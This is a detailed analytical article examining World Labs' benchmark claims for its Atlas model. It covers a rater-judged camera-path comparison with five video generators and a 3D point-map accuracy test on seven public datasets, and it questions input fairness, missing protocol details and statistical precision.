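Each trial started with one image and a sequence of one to three camera motions, such as a pan (turning left or right on the spot), a truck (moving sideways) or a crane (rising or sinking). A sequence of three might be truck left, pan right, then crane up.

World Labs gave every model the image and the path. It gave Atlas the path as a sequence of camera poses, through the model's native camera input. The other models don't accept poses, so World Labs described the path in the text prompt, using standard filmmaking terms. Third-party raters judged which model followed the path better. The win rate is the share of votes that went to Atlas.

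| Rival | Developer | Atlas's win rate | Votes for Atlas per vote for the rival |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MiniMax H3 | MiniMax | 75% | 3.0 |
| Gemini Omni Flash | Google | 81% | 4.3 |
| Happy Horse 1.1 | Alibaba | 86% | 6.1 |
| FLUX 3 | Black Forest Labs | 93% | 13.3 |
| Seedance 2.5 | ByteDance | 94% | 15.7 |

World Labs introduces its two benchmarks by claiming that Atlas "outperforms more specialized models" on both. "More specialized" doesn't fit these five rivals very well, since all are broad video generators and none specialises in camera control. MiniMax, for instance, calls H3 a "general-purpose multimodal generation model".

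### What the unequal input does

Atlas received one exact camera path, whereas a text prompt leaves distances and speeds open. Two camera operators could both follow the instruction "truck left, then crane up" even if one slid half a metre and rose one metre and the other slid three metres and rose five.

World Labs has not explained what it showed raters as the "intended camera path", so it is unclear how much this hurt the rivals. If raters read the same sentence that the rivals received, both operators' videos would count as correct. If raters watched an animation of the exact path, a rival could follow its prompt and still lose, because the prompt did not specify how far to move.

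Atlas had an advantage even if the raters only read the sentence. A text-driven model has to interpret "truck left" and then produce the movement, whereas World Labs had already turned the motion into numbers for Atlas. If a rival interpreted 80% of prompts correctly and produced the right movement in 95% of those cases, it would get 76% of its videos right. If Atlas produced the right movement 90% of the time, it would score higher despite being worse at moving the camera.

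World Labs acknowledges that some rivals might have kept to the path better with "more sophisticated prompt engineering or creative multimodal prompts", but says it used text because that is the most common way to describe camera motions. This is a reasonable basis for comparing products. The test shows that an architect who now types "slowly circle the house" into a video generator would probably get better results by drawing the path in Atlas. But the results don't show whether Atlas represents camera movement better internally.

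World Labs could separate the effect of the model from the effect of its precise camera input without much extra work. It could have a person or language model that has not seen the target path write camera poses from each text prompt, then run Atlas on those poses. Atlas and its rivals would then start from the same information, and raters would judge all the videos against the text. If Atlas still won about 75% of votes against H3, its lead would come mostly from the model, but if its win rate fell to 55%, the precise input would explain most of the lead.

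The unequal input also can't explain why some rivals did so much better than others, since all five received text. World Labs published no comparisons between rivals, but the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to turn pairwise votes into a ranking, gives a rough estimate. It assigns each competitor a strength s and assumes that

P(A beats B) = s_A / (s_A + s_B)

On this scale, Atlas is 3 times as strong as H3 and 15.7 times as strong as Seedance 2.5. H3 is therefore about 5.2 times as strong as Seedance and should win about 84% of votes against it. H3's lead over Seedance is larger than Atlas's lead over H3.

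Some of this gap may come from the wording of the prompts. Google warns in its developer documentation that Gemini Omni Flash tries by default to create a video with a few shots, and that users who want a single continuous shot must ask for one. ByteDance promotes Seedance 2.5 as able to arrange several connected shots into a story. A cut in the middle of a clip breaks the camera path, however well the model handles each shot. If World Labs wrote only "truck left, then crane up", unwanted cuts may have spoiled some of the rivals' videos.

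H3 may have suffered less from plain prompts because, according to MiniMax, a separate module refines the user's instructions and converts them into a form the video model can readily understand. ByteDance's example prompts for Seedance, by contrast, are long and detailed. One divides a 15-second clip into four timed segments, each with its own camera directions. World Labs has not published any of its prompts, so outsiders cannot check whether they suited some models better than others.

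### Camera controls the rivals already had

World Labs is right that the five rivals don't accept camera poses as numbers, judging by documentation from their developers and hosting platforms. But several had other ways to specify a camera movement without relying on words alone.

Seedance 2.5 had the most precise camera-control feature, although it did worst in the test. ByteDance's *One-take Creation, Flexible Referencing* (2026), published on 31 July, describes the feature, called clay render referencing. The user builds a rough scene from untextured 3D models, sets the camera angles and motion paths, and gives it to Seedance as a guide. In one of ByteDance's examples, the model is told to take camera movement, pacing and changes of shot size from the clay render, and characters, materials and lighting from an image. The Next Web's *ByteDance unveils Seedance 2.5, a 30-second native 4K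 AI video model* had already listed "3D white models" among the accepted inputs in June.

A clay render can convey much of the information in a list of poses, since the camera inside the 3D program follows an exact path, but ByteDance gives no figures for how closely Seedance follows that path. Using the feature in World Labs' test would also have meant the extra work of building a rough 3D version of each input image. On 31 July, ByteDance described access through its developer interface as "coming soon", so a tester might have had to enter every trial by hand on one of its consumer platforms.

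H3 can copy camera movement from a video. MiniMax's launch post includes a prompt for "the Hitchcock camera movement from Video 1", presumably the dolly zoom, in which the camera moves towards or away from the subject while the lens zooms the opposite way. A tester could animate a camera along the exact target path in Blender, render a plain room through it and upload the clip as the reference.

That would still not give a clean comparison. Scenario, a platform that hosts H3, says users can't combine reference images and videos with a fixed first frame. A tester would have to choose between starting the video on the input image and giving H3 a reference video of the camera movement. If the image were supplied only as a reference, H3 might change the layout, and raters would then be comparing two different scenes.

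The evidence conflicts on whether Gemini Omni Flash can take camera movement from a reference video. PhoneArena's *Google's newest AI model lets you edit video*, from the model's launch in May, suggests using one for this purpose. Google's developer documentation from late August describes video references only as a way to show characters or objects, and limits them to three clips of up to three seconds each. Perhaps the consumer app could do more than the developer interface.

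World Labs also gives no version number for Gemini Omni, although it does for the other four models. Google's *Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash lets you build with more control* announced the new version only days before the Atlas launch, so the raters may well have judged the older one.

FLUX 3 accepts keyframes, which are images that the video must match at set times. Scenario's *BFL* listed this mode on 18 August, and Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3 Video*, as it stood in November, allows up to ten keyframes. These could define a camera path quite precisely, but somebody first has to make pictures of the scene from the right positions. When there is only one input image, making those pictures is the task the model is being tested on.

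Happy Horse 1.1 is the only rival for which text was clearly the normal way to control the camera. Cloudflare's *HappyHorse 1.1 I2V* lists an image and an optional text prompt as the model's inputs. Artlist (2026), which offers the model to video creators, describes its camera control as "prompt-driven" and less granular than in tools with explicit camera controls.

| Rival | Camera control beyond text | Main difficulty in World Labs' test |
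| --- | --- | --- |
| MiniMax H3 | Reference video | Can't be combined with a fixed first frame |
| Gemini Omni Flash | Reference video, according to PhoneArena | Google's developer documentation doesn't describe it |
| Happy Horse 1.1 | None in the Cloudflare or Artlist descriptions | Text is the only option |
| FLUX 3 | Keyframes at set times | Needs pictures from the new viewpoints |
| Seedance 2.5 | Clay renders, reference video | Needs a rough 3D scene for each image |

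World Labs could therefore have run a stronger version of the test for at least two rivals, Seedance and H3, though neither version would have been perfectly fair. The missing Seedance result matters most, because Seedance lost 94% of votes with a text prompt and could have done far better if shown the camera path.

### Camera-controlled models left out of the test

World Labs calls its rivals "a selection of top-performing video models" but doesn't explain how it selected them. None of them was built mainly for camera control.

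Several such systems existed. CameraCtrl, a research method from 2024, adds camera-pose input to a video model. Stable Virtual Camera, which Stability AI released in March 2025, takes one or more photographs and a camera path and generates the views along it. Nvidia's GEN3C, from the same month, estimates the depth of the input image, builds a point cloud, renders it along the path and uses a video model to fill the holes. Researchers can download all three. They were old by September 2026 and would probably have produced worse-looking video than Atlas, but World Labs asked its raters to judge the camera path rather than visual quality.

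Commercial camera controls were also available. The Letter Two's *Adobe Firefly Adds Video Tools, FLUX.2 Model, and Unlimited Generations* (2025) describes a camera motion reference tool that controls how the camera moves through a scene. So Adobe had been selling a dedicated camera control for more than eight months when World Labs published its results.

World Labs could also have compared Atlas with its own product, Marble. Ordinary graphics software draws a Marble splat scene from exactly the pose the user specifies, so a video made this way always follows the specified path. Atlas could hardly beat it on path-following, so any advantage would have to be in something else, such as sharper frames or a more complete scene. That comparison would be more useful to a customer choosing between the two products than any of the five World Labs ran.

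### What World Labs has not published about the test

The launch post covers the test in a few short paragraphs and a chart. World Labs lists no later post about it in its index up to 12 November. The missing information includes:

- the number of images, camera paths and trials
- the number of raters, who they were and how many votes each one cast
- the exact question, and how raters saw the intended path
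- whether raters could declare a tie, and how World Labs counted ties
- how often raters agreed about the same pair of videos
- the text prompts, settings and clip lengths for each rival
- how many videos each model generated per trial, and how World Labs chose which one to show
- separate win rates for paths with one, two and three motions.

Some of these details could change the results a good deal. AI video generators give a different result each time, so it matters whether raters saw the first attempt or the best of several. If a model follows a path correctly half the time, a tester who makes four videos and keeps the best will have a correct one about 94% of the time. There is no evidence that World Labs favoured Atlas in this way, but it could remove the doubt by publishing its selection rule, such as "first output only, for every model".

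Clip length could also matter. H3 makes clips of 5 to 15 seconds, and three consecutive motions in a five-second clip get less than two seconds each. At that length, a rater may struggle to tell a pan from a truck. Both shift the picture sideways, and the clearest difference is that nearby objects move faster than distant ones during a truck. Raters without film experience might not know this unless World Labs explained it.

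SiliconANGLE called the test a "blind human evaluation", which normally means that raters don't know which model made which video. World Labs doesn't describe it as blind in the launch post. Even with the names hidden, raters might have learned to recognise Atlas. MiniMax, Google, ByteDance and Black Forest Labs all sell models that generate sound along with the picture, but Atlas doesn't work with sound. The rivals also tend to animate people and objects, while Atlas mainly models places and handles only some motion. Muting the clips and choosing images of empty rooms or landscapes would have made these differences less noticeable.

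Images of still places would also make the question easier to answer. If a dog runs left while the camera trucks right, a rater has to separate the dog's movement from the camera's. A rival model that animates the dog, as its developer intended, could lose votes because the camera movement is harder to see.

The raters came from outside the company, which is better than asking staff. But World Labs chose the images, paths, prompts, rivals and question, so the test wasn't independent.

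### How precise the win rates are

Without the number of votes, readers can't calculate a margin of error for any of the five results. They can work out what it would be for different vote counts. For n independent votes and a win rate p, the approximate 95% margin is

±1.96 · √(p(1 − p) / n)

The 75% result against H3 would have a margin of error of about 8.5 percentage points either way with 100 votes, and about 2.7 with 1,000. The margin is smaller for more one-sided results. At 94%, it would be about 4.7 points with 100 votes and 1.5 with 1,000.

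Atlas's lead is unlikely to be due to chance, even if the sample was small. If raters had no real preference, one model or the other would get at least 15 of 20 votes only about 4% of the time. With 100 votes, a 75% result would be extremely unlikely to arise by chance. The order of the rivals is less certain. World Labs would need roughly 365 independent votes for each of H3 and Gemini Omni Flash to distinguish their results, which differ by 6 points. The one-point difference between FLUX 3 and Seedance 2.5 means almost nothing unless World Labs collected several thousand votes.

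These figures assume that every vote is independent, which is unlikely if several people judged the same two videos. When one video has an obvious mistake, ten raters will probably all notice it, and their ten votes carry little more information than one. Statisticians often approximate the effect as

effective votes = n / (1 + (m − 1) · ρ)

where m is the number of votes on each pair of videos and ρ measures how strongly those votes go together, from 0 for independent votes to 1 for unanimous ones. Suppose World Labs collected 1,000 votes against H3, ten on each of 100 pairs. With ρ at 0.3, these are worth about 270 independent votes, and the margin grows from 2.7 to 5.2 points. With ρ at 1, they are worth only 100, and the margin is back to 8.5.

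The five win rates may also not be independent, because World Labs might have generated one Atlas video for each path and used it in the comparisons with all five rivals. If so, a few unusually good Atlas videos would raise all five rates. Collecting more votes wouldn't fix this, but using more images and generating several videos for each path would.

World Labs labels its chart "Share of voters choosing Atlas", while Rubloff reports that raters chose Atlas over H3 "75 percent of the time". A share of voters can be quite different from a share of votes. If ten raters each judge 20 pairs and choose Atlas in 15, Atlas gets 75% of the votes, but all ten raters preferred it more often than not. The chart's percentages are most likely shares of votes, which is the usual measure, in which case 75% doesn't mean that three out of four people prefer Atlas.

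Ties add another uncertainty. If 60% of votes went to Atlas, 20% to H3 and 20% to "no difference", Atlas's win rate would be 75% if World Labs left out the ties and 70% if it counted each tie as half a vote for each model.

### The claim about complex paths

World Labs also says that Atlas's advantage "grows as camera trajectories become more complex". This would be important if true, since professional shots often combine several movements, but World Labs published no figures to support it. Each path contained one, two or three motions, so three win rates per rival, one for each number of motions, would be enough to show whether the advantage grows.

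The claim is believable, partly because the unequal input could produce such a pattern on its own. Suppose a rival carries out each motion correctly 80% of the time, Atlas never makes a mistake, and raters choose at random when both videos are right. Atlas's win rate on a path with k motions is then

1 − 0.8ᵏ / 2

This comes to 60% for one motion, 68% for two and about 74% for three. The percentage rises because each added motion gives the rival another chance to misinterpret an instruction, a risk Atlas doesn't have. The rival is no worse at the third motion than at the first. A growing lead would therefore be useful for customers to know about, but it would not show that Atlas handles complex movement better when both models are given the exact path.

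The overall win rate depends on the mix of paths. In the same calculation, Atlas would beat the imaginary rival 60% of the time in a test of only single pans and 74% of the time in a test of only three-part paths, with no change in either model. World Labs doesn't report how many paths of each kind it used, so customers can't use the overall win rates to predict results on their own shots.

Splitting the results by kind of path would also make each win rate less precise. If World Labs collected 100 votes per rival and divided them equally among the three kinds, each win rate near 75% would have a margin of error of about 15 points, so a real increase from 68% to 74% would be too small to detect.

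### What the raters did not judge

The published question covers only the camera path. A video could win a vote despite blurred faces, melting furniture or a room that no longer matches the input image. Raters might have marked such videos down anyway, since people find it hard to ignore ugly pictures, but that would make the result harder to interpret. Asking raters separately about the path and the image quality of each pair would show whether Atlas gives up quality for control.

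A win rate also doesn't measure the size of a win. Atlas could get nearly all the votes by following every path only slightly better than a rival. If both models followed the paths badly, one would still have to win. A studio that needs a shot to match footage it has already filmed cares more about how far the camera strays from the path than about which generator strays less.

The trials were also simpler than the uses World Labs promotes most. Each began with one image and had at most three motions. The results don't cover one-minute videos, paths through several reference images, or a camera that leaves a room and returns.

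Finally, World Labs advertises "pixel-perfect camera control", but this test didn't measure anything in pixels. For a camera that only turns, the required accuracy is easy to calculate. Consider a frame 2,560 pixels wide with a horizontal field of view of 60 degrees. Its focal length, expressed in pixels, is

f = 1280 / tan 30° ≈ 2217

If the camera pans by an angle θ, an object at the centre of the frame moves by f · tan θ. An error of one degree shifts it by about 39 pixels, and the pan must be accurate to about 0.026 degrees to keep the error below one pixel. No rater comparing two videos by eye could see a difference that small. A rater could prefer Atlas in every trial even if its camera were off by a degree or more.

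When a camera moves sideways, one photograph isn't enough to determine where an object should appear in the new frame. If the camera moves a distance b, an object at distance Z shifts by f · b / Z, where f is the focal length in pixels. If the camera moves half a metre, an object 3 metres away shifts by about 370 pixels, but one 3.3 metres away shifts by about 336. The correct distance can't be worked out from the photograph alone, because a small room seen from close up can look exactly like a larger one seen from further away. To test "pixel-perfect" control of a moving camera, World Labs would need scenes with known distances and would have to give the model the scale. Software could then estimate the camera's position from the generated frames, but the launch post contains no such measurement.

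## The 3D reconstruction test on seven datasets

World Labs' second benchmark compares Atlas's output with measured distances instead of collecting opinions. Across seven public datasets, Atlas's 3D points were off by an average of about 2.5% of the true distance. The best of five rival models, Pi3X, averaged 2.9%. Atlas's lead over another rival, VGGT-Ω, is much larger but harder to interpret, because VGGT-Ω cannot accept the camera poses that Atlas received.

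### The task and the error measure

In each trial, World Labs gives a model a set of photographs and the camera pose for each one. The views are "sparse", meaning few and usually well separated. The model returns a point map, with one 3D point per pixel. Atlas can do this in the mode that predicts depth only for the input pixels, so the test leaves out the parts of a scene that Atlas invents.

World Labs scores the point maps by AbsRel, the mean absolute relative error. It doesn't give a formula, but the usual one is

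AbsRel = (1/N) · Σᵢ ‖P̂ᵢ − Pᵢ‖ / ‖Pᵢ‖

where Pᵢ is the true position of the point in pixel i relative to the camera, P̂ᵢ is the predicted position, and N is the number of pixels with a true position to compare against. The version for depth is simpler. *Déjà View* (2026), a paper on a reconstruction model, defines it as the mean absolute depth error divided by the true depth.

If a lamp is 4 metres away and the model places it 10 centimetres off, the relative error is 0.025. World Labs reports errors in thousandths, so this would appear as 25. Atlas's average is 25.3, which corresponds to an error of about 7.6 centimetres at a distance of 3 metres.

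An average error of 2.5% can describe very different reconstructions. A model would get that score if every point were off by 2.5%, or if 95% of points were off by 1% and the other 5% by 31%. An architect could work with the first room, which would be slightly out of shape, but would have to clean up the second, which would be mostly accurate with bits of furniture hanging in mid-air. World Labs reports only AbsRel, while *VGGT-Ω* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also reports the share of predicted depths within a factor of 1.25 of the truth, which helps to tell such cases apart.

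### The results and what drives the average

Scores in the table are in thousandths, and lower is better. A, B and C are the three baselines with averages of 34.7, 39.3 and 47.7.

| Dataset | Scenes | Atlas | Pi3X | VGGT-Ω | A | B | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DTU | Small objects | 8.6 | 11.1 | 9.7 | 16.2 | 11.9 | 18.2 |
| ETH3D | Buildings, rooms, outdoor areas | 9.3 | 18.7 | 11.4 | 25.4 | 23.8 | 34.8 |
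| KITTI | Streets, from a car | 60.0 | 60.2 | 101.4 | 74.8 | 93.3 | 115.3 |
| NRGBD | Computer-made rooms | 6.5 | 13.3 | 10.5 | 17.5 | 11.3 | 20.2 |
| 7-Scenes | Rooms | 37.8 | 39.3 | 45.2 | 44.4 | 50.8 | 47.4 |
| Tanks and Temples | Large objects, buildings | 42.4 | 42.4 | 40.2 | 47.0 | 55.1 | 60.8 |
| ScanNet | Rooms | 12.4 | 15.7 | 36.6 | 17.4 | 29.0 | 37.0 |
| Average | | 25.3 | 28.7 | 36.4 | 34.7 | 39.3 | 47.7 |

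Atlas has the lowest error on six of the seven datasets, although its lead on KITTI is only 0.2 thousandths. VGGT-Ω has the lowest error on the seventh, Tanks and Temples, where Atlas ties with Pi3X.

The average is a plain mean of the seven scores. Atlas leads Pi3X by about 12% and VGGT-Ω by about 31%, but the two leads come from almost entirely different datasets.

| Dataset | Pi3X's error minus Atlas's | Share of Atlas's lead | VGGT-Ω's error minus Atlas's | Share of Atlas's lead |
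| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DTU | 2.5 | 11% | 1.1 | 1% |
| ETH3D | 9.4 | 40% | 2.1 | 3% |
| KITTI | 0.2 | 1% | 41.4 | 53% |
| NRGBD | 6.8 | 29% | 4.0 | 5% |
| 7-Scenes | 1.5 | 6% | 7.4 | 9% |
| Tanks and Temples | 0.0 | 0% | −2.2 | −3% |
| ScanNet | 3.3 | 14% | 24.2 | 31% |

About two thirds of Atlas's lead over Pi3X comes from ETH3D and NRGBD, while about 84% of its lead over VGGT-Ω comes from KITTI and ScanNet. Without KITTI and ScanNet, the averages would be 20.9 for Atlas, 23.4 for VGGT-Ω and 25.0 for Pi3X, so the two baselines would swap places.

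The average weights each dataset equally, but datasets with larger errors affect it more. KITTI accounts for a third of Atlas's total error, while DTU, ETH3D and NRGBD together account for 14%. Halving Atlas's error on DTU would lower the average by 0.6 thousandths, the same as cutting its error on KITTI by 7%.

In the comparison with Pi3X, this actually works against Atlas. The two models are nearly level on the three datasets with the largest errors, KITTI, 7-Scenes and Tanks and Temples. On the other four, Atlas's error is 37% lower. One way to give proportional improvements equal weight is to take the geometric mean of the error ratios,

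(r₁ · r₂ · … · r₇)^(1/7)

where each r is Atlas's error on one dataset divided by Pi3X's. This comes to about 0.76, which would be a 24% lead instead of 12%. Neither figure is the correct one. A customer who scans furniture should look at DTU and ignore KITTI, and a robotics firm working outdoors might do the opposite.

A customer could also pick a different specialist model for each kind of scene. Choosing the best of the five baselines on each dataset would give an average of 26.7, about 5% behind Atlas. But the customer would have to know in advance which model to choose.

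World Labs gives no margins of error, and some of these datasets are small. The commonly used version of ETH3D has 13 scenes. If World Labs used all of them and weighted them equally, the whole ETH3D gap could come from one scene where Pi3X's relative error was 12 percentage points higher than Atlas's. Scores for each scene would show whether Atlas is consistently better or Pi3X failed badly on one or two scenes.

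### Re-running the baselines and comparing them with published scores

World Labs ran all five models itself instead of copying the baselines' scores from their papers, to "ensure a common and fair evaluation protocol". This is good practice, as the published scores for VGGT-Ω show. The next table compares depth errors from Wang and colleagues, converted to thousandths, with World Labs' figures.

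| Model | Tested by | 7-Scenes | NRGBD | ETH3D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Atlas | World Labs | 37.8 | 6.5 | 9.3 |
| VGGT-Ω | World Labs | 45.2 | 10.5 | 11.4 |
| VGGT-Ω, 1 billion parameters | Wang and colleagues | 58 | 10 | 12 |
| VGGT-Ω, 10 billion parameters | Wang and colleagues | 50 | 7 | 9 |
| Pi3X | World Labs | 39.3 | 13.3 | 18.7 |
| π³ | Wang and colleagues | 68 | 11 | 16 |
| Depth Anything 3 | Wang and colleagues | 63 | 10 | 15 |
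| MapAnything | Wang and colleagues | 70 | 22 | 35 |
| VGGT | Wang and colleagues | 73 | 19 | 36 |

The protocols match only loosely. Wang and colleagues scored depth rather than point maps, and used ten random frames from each scene. On 7-Scenes, VGGT-Ω did considerably better in World Labs' test than in its developers' own. Atlas would have appeared to lead by 35% if World Labs had compared its 37.8 with the published 58. Under World Labs' common protocol, the lead is 16%.

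World Labs' scores for VGGT-Ω on NRGBD and ETH3D are very close to the published scores for the 1-billion-parameter version, which suggests that World Labs tested this version and ran it competently. The published depth errors for the 10-billion-parameter version on these datasets are 7 and 9, about the same as Atlas's point-map errors. Atlas might therefore have no lead over the larger version on either, although a proper comparison would need to test both models under the same protocol.

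The scores also give clues to which models A, B and C are. C's errors of 20.2 on NRGBD and 34.8 on ETH3D are similar to those of both VGGT and MapAnything. B's error of 11.3 on NRGBD is consistent with Depth Anything 3 or π³, though its ETH3D error is well above the published figures for either. A doesn't closely match any of these models, but could be MapAnything with camera poses added. These are guesses, because changing the test protocol can change a score by more than the difference between two models.

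Pi3X is an extended version of π³ that can take camera poses as an optional input, and with them it should usually do better than π³. In World Labs' test, however, its errors on NRGBD and ETH3D were somewhat higher than those Wang and colleagues published for π³. The different protocols may explain this, but it would be worth checking how World Labs set up Pi3X, because these two datasets supply most of Atlas's lead over it. Even if Pi3X had matched π³'s published scores on both, Atlas would still lead by just under 10%.

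A small setup mistake can spoil a baseline's results without causing an obvious failure. Some programs describe a camera pose as the conversion from the camera's coordinates to the scene's, and others use the reverse. A tester who passes the wrong one gives the model incorrect camera positions, but the model may still return a plausible room with a poor score. Other researchers could find such a mistake in about an hour if World Labs published the scripts. Without them, as Rubloff noted, readers can rely only on World Labs' own reproduction of the baselines.

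Publishing such code is common in this field. Keetha, Müller and colleagues (2025) released the code for their *MapAnything* benchmarks. *Free Geometry* (2026), a paper on improving existing reconstruction models, uses the official data loaders and scoring programs of the DVLT benchmark, which covers DTU, ETH3D and 7-Scenes. World Labs could have reported Atlas's scores on such a shared benchmark as well as its own, at least for those three datasets.

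### Which models could use the camera poses

Camera poses make this task much easier. A model that knows each camera's pose and lens only has to estimate how far away each point is. To see this, let r be the pixel's direction in the camera's coordinates and R the camera's orientation. If the true depth is d and the model predicts d̂, the predicted point misses by (d̂ − d) · R · r, and the true point lies at d · R · r from the camera. The relative error is therefore

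|d̂ − d| / d

This is just the depth error. A model that isn't given camera poses has to work out where each camera was and which way it faced, and any mistake in either also moves the points.

The extra error can be large. Turning a camera by one degree shifts every point in its view by about 1.7% (17 thousandths) of the point's distance, which is more than Atlas's error on DTU, ETH3D, NRGBD or ScanNet.

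World Labs writes that "the model receives a set of images and their camera poses", which reads as though every model did. That can't be literally true of VGGT-Ω, which Wang and colleagues designed to take only images and predict the cameras and depth maps itself. World Labs could have let VGGT-Ω estimate the poses and scored the resulting points, which would put VGGT-Ω at a disadvantage. Or it could have taken only VGGT-Ω's depth maps and placed the points using the true poses, which would be much fairer. World Labs doesn't explain which it did.

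Some evidence supports the first possibility. On KITTI, Atlas, Pi3X and A have errors of 60 to 75, while the other three models have errors of 93 to 115. The same three models lead on ScanNet, with errors of 12 to 17, compared with 29 to 37 for the others. Atlas and Pi3X both accept poses, and Keetha and colleagues write that MapAnything does too. If A is MapAnything, pose input would explain the split. It would also explain much of Atlas's lead over VGGT-Ω, since most of that lead comes from these two datasets.

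A list of baseline names wouldn't settle this. Depth Anything 3, for instance, can run with or without poses.

*Learning 3D Reconstruction with Priors in Test Time* (2026) supports the general point that this extra information helps. It describes a way to give camera parameters to VGGT and π³, which do not normally accept them. Both models' point maps improved on all benchmarks tested. World Labs could try something similar with VGGT-Ω.

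NRGBD gives the clearest comparison between Atlas and VGGT-Ω because VGGT-Ω estimates camera poses there very well. Wang and colleagues use a score that is 100 when every estimate is perfect and 0 when every error exceeds three degrees. The 1-billion-parameter version of VGGT-Ω scores 89.7 on NRGBD and 29.6 on 7-Scenes. If all image pairs in a dataset had the same error, those scores would mean errors of about 0.3 and 2.1 degrees. Missing poses can therefore explain little of Atlas's 38% lower error on NRGBD, so this result is better evidence for Atlas's ability than the much larger gap on KITTI.

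The comparison with Pi3X is also more informative than the one with VGGT-Ω if World Labs gave Pi3X the poses. Running Pi3X with and without the poses would show how much they help on each dataset.

Most customers don't have exact camera poses. When someone photographs a flat with a phone, software usually has to estimate the poses from the overlap between pictures, and Atlas's benchmark scores leave out the errors from that step. To predict these customers' results, World Labs would have to estimate the poses from the photographs, feed them into Atlas, and compare the output with VGGT-Ω's.

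### Choices that World Labs left open

Four other choices could change the scores, and scale alignment is probably the most important. Photographs alone don't determine a scene's size, so evaluators often rescale a prediction to fit the true scene before measuring the error. If a model gets the shape of a kitchen exactly right but makes everything 5% too large, its error is 50 thousandths without rescaling and 0 with it. A model with camera poses in metres can calculate the scale from the distances between cameras, so a test without rescaling would favour Atlas over VGGT-Ω.

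Evaluators also differ in how much they align the predicted point cloud with the true one. *Free Geometry* fits one scale, rotation and shift to the whole cloud. *Learning 3D Reconstruction with Priors in Test Time* uses π³'s protocol, which makes a similar fit, then repeatedly matches predicted points to nearby true ones and adjusts the cloud to bring them closer. This second method hides more of the reconstruction error. Rescaling each photograph separately would hide even more, including cases where the same table is reconstructed at different sizes from two views.

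World Labs also had to decide which pixels to score. The sky has no depth, and sensors leave gaps on glass and dark surfaces. For 7-Scenes, *Free Geometry* keeps only depths between 0.1 and 10 metres. An evaluator might also drop pixels at the edges of objects, where errors are largest. That would improve every model's score, but not necessarily by the same amount.

World Labs also doesn't specify the number of photographs. *DAGE* (2026), another reconstruction paper, takes every 200th frame of a 7-Scenes recording for its sparse test and every 40th for its dense one, which gives 5 or 25 photographs from 1,000 frames. A model given only 5 may have to guess much of the room from what it has learned about other rooms, and a generative model like Atlas could be unusually good at this. A specialist reconstruction model might catch up with 25, since most surfaces would appear in several pictures.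 Scores for 2, 3, 5, 10 and 25 photographs would show whether it does, and would also test World Labs' claim that two or three are typically enough.

The last choice is which scenes to use. *Free Geometry* tests on 22 DTU objects and 18 recordings from 7-Scenes, but other papers use different selections. For ScanNet, it matters whether World Labs used only the official test rooms, because models often train on the rest. Wang and colleagues list the ScanNet series among VGGT-Ω's training data, but World Labs has not listed any training data for Atlas. There is also a separate contamination warning about VGGT-Ω.

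### Errors in the reference measurements

The "true" distances contain errors too, and these limit how much a small gap between two models can mean.

ETH3D is among the most reliable of the seven datasets. Its creators measured the scenes with a laser scanner, and *ReFineR* (2026), a paper on matching photographs to 3D scans, reports centimetre-level precision for the points and sub-pixel alignment with the cameras. At a distance of 5 metres, Atlas's average error on ETH3D would be about 4.7 centimetres and Pi3X's about 9.4. Scan errors are unlikely to explain a difference that large.

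ScanNet's reference depth comes from a consumer sensor attached to a tablet. Atlas's and Pi3X's scores on ScanNet differ by 3.3 thousandths, or about 7 millimetres at 2 metres. Sensors of this kind are often off by a centimetre or more at that range. Averaging over millions of pixels partly cancels random errors but not systematic ones. If a sensor consistently places walls a little too far away, a model trained on depth from similar sensors may learn to do the same and score better than a model that places the walls correctly.

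Even random noise makes good models look more alike. If the model's error m and the reference error r are independent, the measured error is roughly

√(m² + r²)

If the reference error were 10 thousandths, models with true errors of 4 and 8 would have measured errors of about 10.8 and 12.8, so the model that is twice as accurate would appear only 16% better. Atlas's real advantage over Pi3X on ScanNet could therefore be larger than it appears, or the measured advantage could come partly from reproducing the sensor's systematic errors. The gap between Atlas and VGGT-Ω is almost 5 centimetres at 2 metres, which is too large for ordinary sensor noise to explain.

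The problem with 7-Scenes is that its creators recorded colour and depth with two separate cameras in a Kinect, a games-console sensor, and published the images without aligning them. *Pow3R-SLAM* (2026), a paper on real-time mapping, reports that this misplaces edges by 20 to 40 pixels. If a chair is 2 metres away and the wall behind it is 4 metres away, a correct prediction for the chair near a misplaced edge is compared with the wall and appears 50% wrong. A correct prediction for the wall can appear 100% wrong. If this affects 2% of pixels, it adds about 15 thousandths to the average error, ten times the gap between Atlas and Pi3X.

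*Free Geometry* uses depth already aligned with the colour camera. World Labs doesn't say whether it did the same. The six models' errors range from 37.8 to 50.8 on 7-Scenes and from 9.3 to 34.8 on ETH3D. One would expect the narrower range on 7-Scenes if much of the error there came from the reference.

The camera poses are the weak point of Tanks and Temples. *ReFineR* had to estimate them by matching points in the photographs to the laser scans by hand, with an average error of around 2 pixels. *Glob3R* (2026), a paper on working out camera positions, states that the dataset has no accurate ground-truth poses. It also rejects poses from COLMAP, the standard software for the job, as a substitute because those are estimates too.

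World Labs needed poses for these scenes both as input and, most likely, to find the true point for each pixel. Errors in the poses would affect every model's score, but they could lower it more for a model that relies on the supplied poses than for one that works from the images alone. This may be why VGGT-Ω beat both Atlas and Pi3X only on Tanks and Temples, though it could also be that VGGT-Ω is better at large buildings.

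### How far the claim extends

Near the top of its post, World Labs claims that Atlas beats state-of-the-art reconstruction models in general. In the benchmark section, it claims only that Atlas outperforms "the best specialized open-source reconstruction models". The results support only the narrower claim, and only for the five models tested. World Labs had a practical reason to test only open models, since it could run them on its own computers with full control over the inputs. But customers can also buy closed commercial software, and they may want to know whether Atlas beats that too.

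Many of them already use photogrammetry, which calculates a 3D scene from overlapping photographs. A commenter in the thread johnsutor started asked whether Atlas could replace it when accuracy matters. Nobody answered, and the benchmark results don't show whether it could. Photogrammetry usually works from dozens or hundreds of pictures, so a useful comparison would give each method the photographs it needs and report both the error and the time spent taking them. Atlas might be less accurate and still be the better choice for an estate agent with six photos of a house.

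Point maps measure only the geometry of what the input photographs show, so they don't test World Labs' claim that Atlas is a major step towards solving novel view synthesis from a few images. A model could place every visible point correctly and still produce a blurred picture from a new position. Researchers usually test new views by holding back a real photograph and comparing it with the model's image of the same view. *Glob3R*, for example, reports image-quality scores for Pi3X on Tanks and Temples. World Labs published no such scores for Atlas.

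## The contamination notice on the VGGT-Ω baseline

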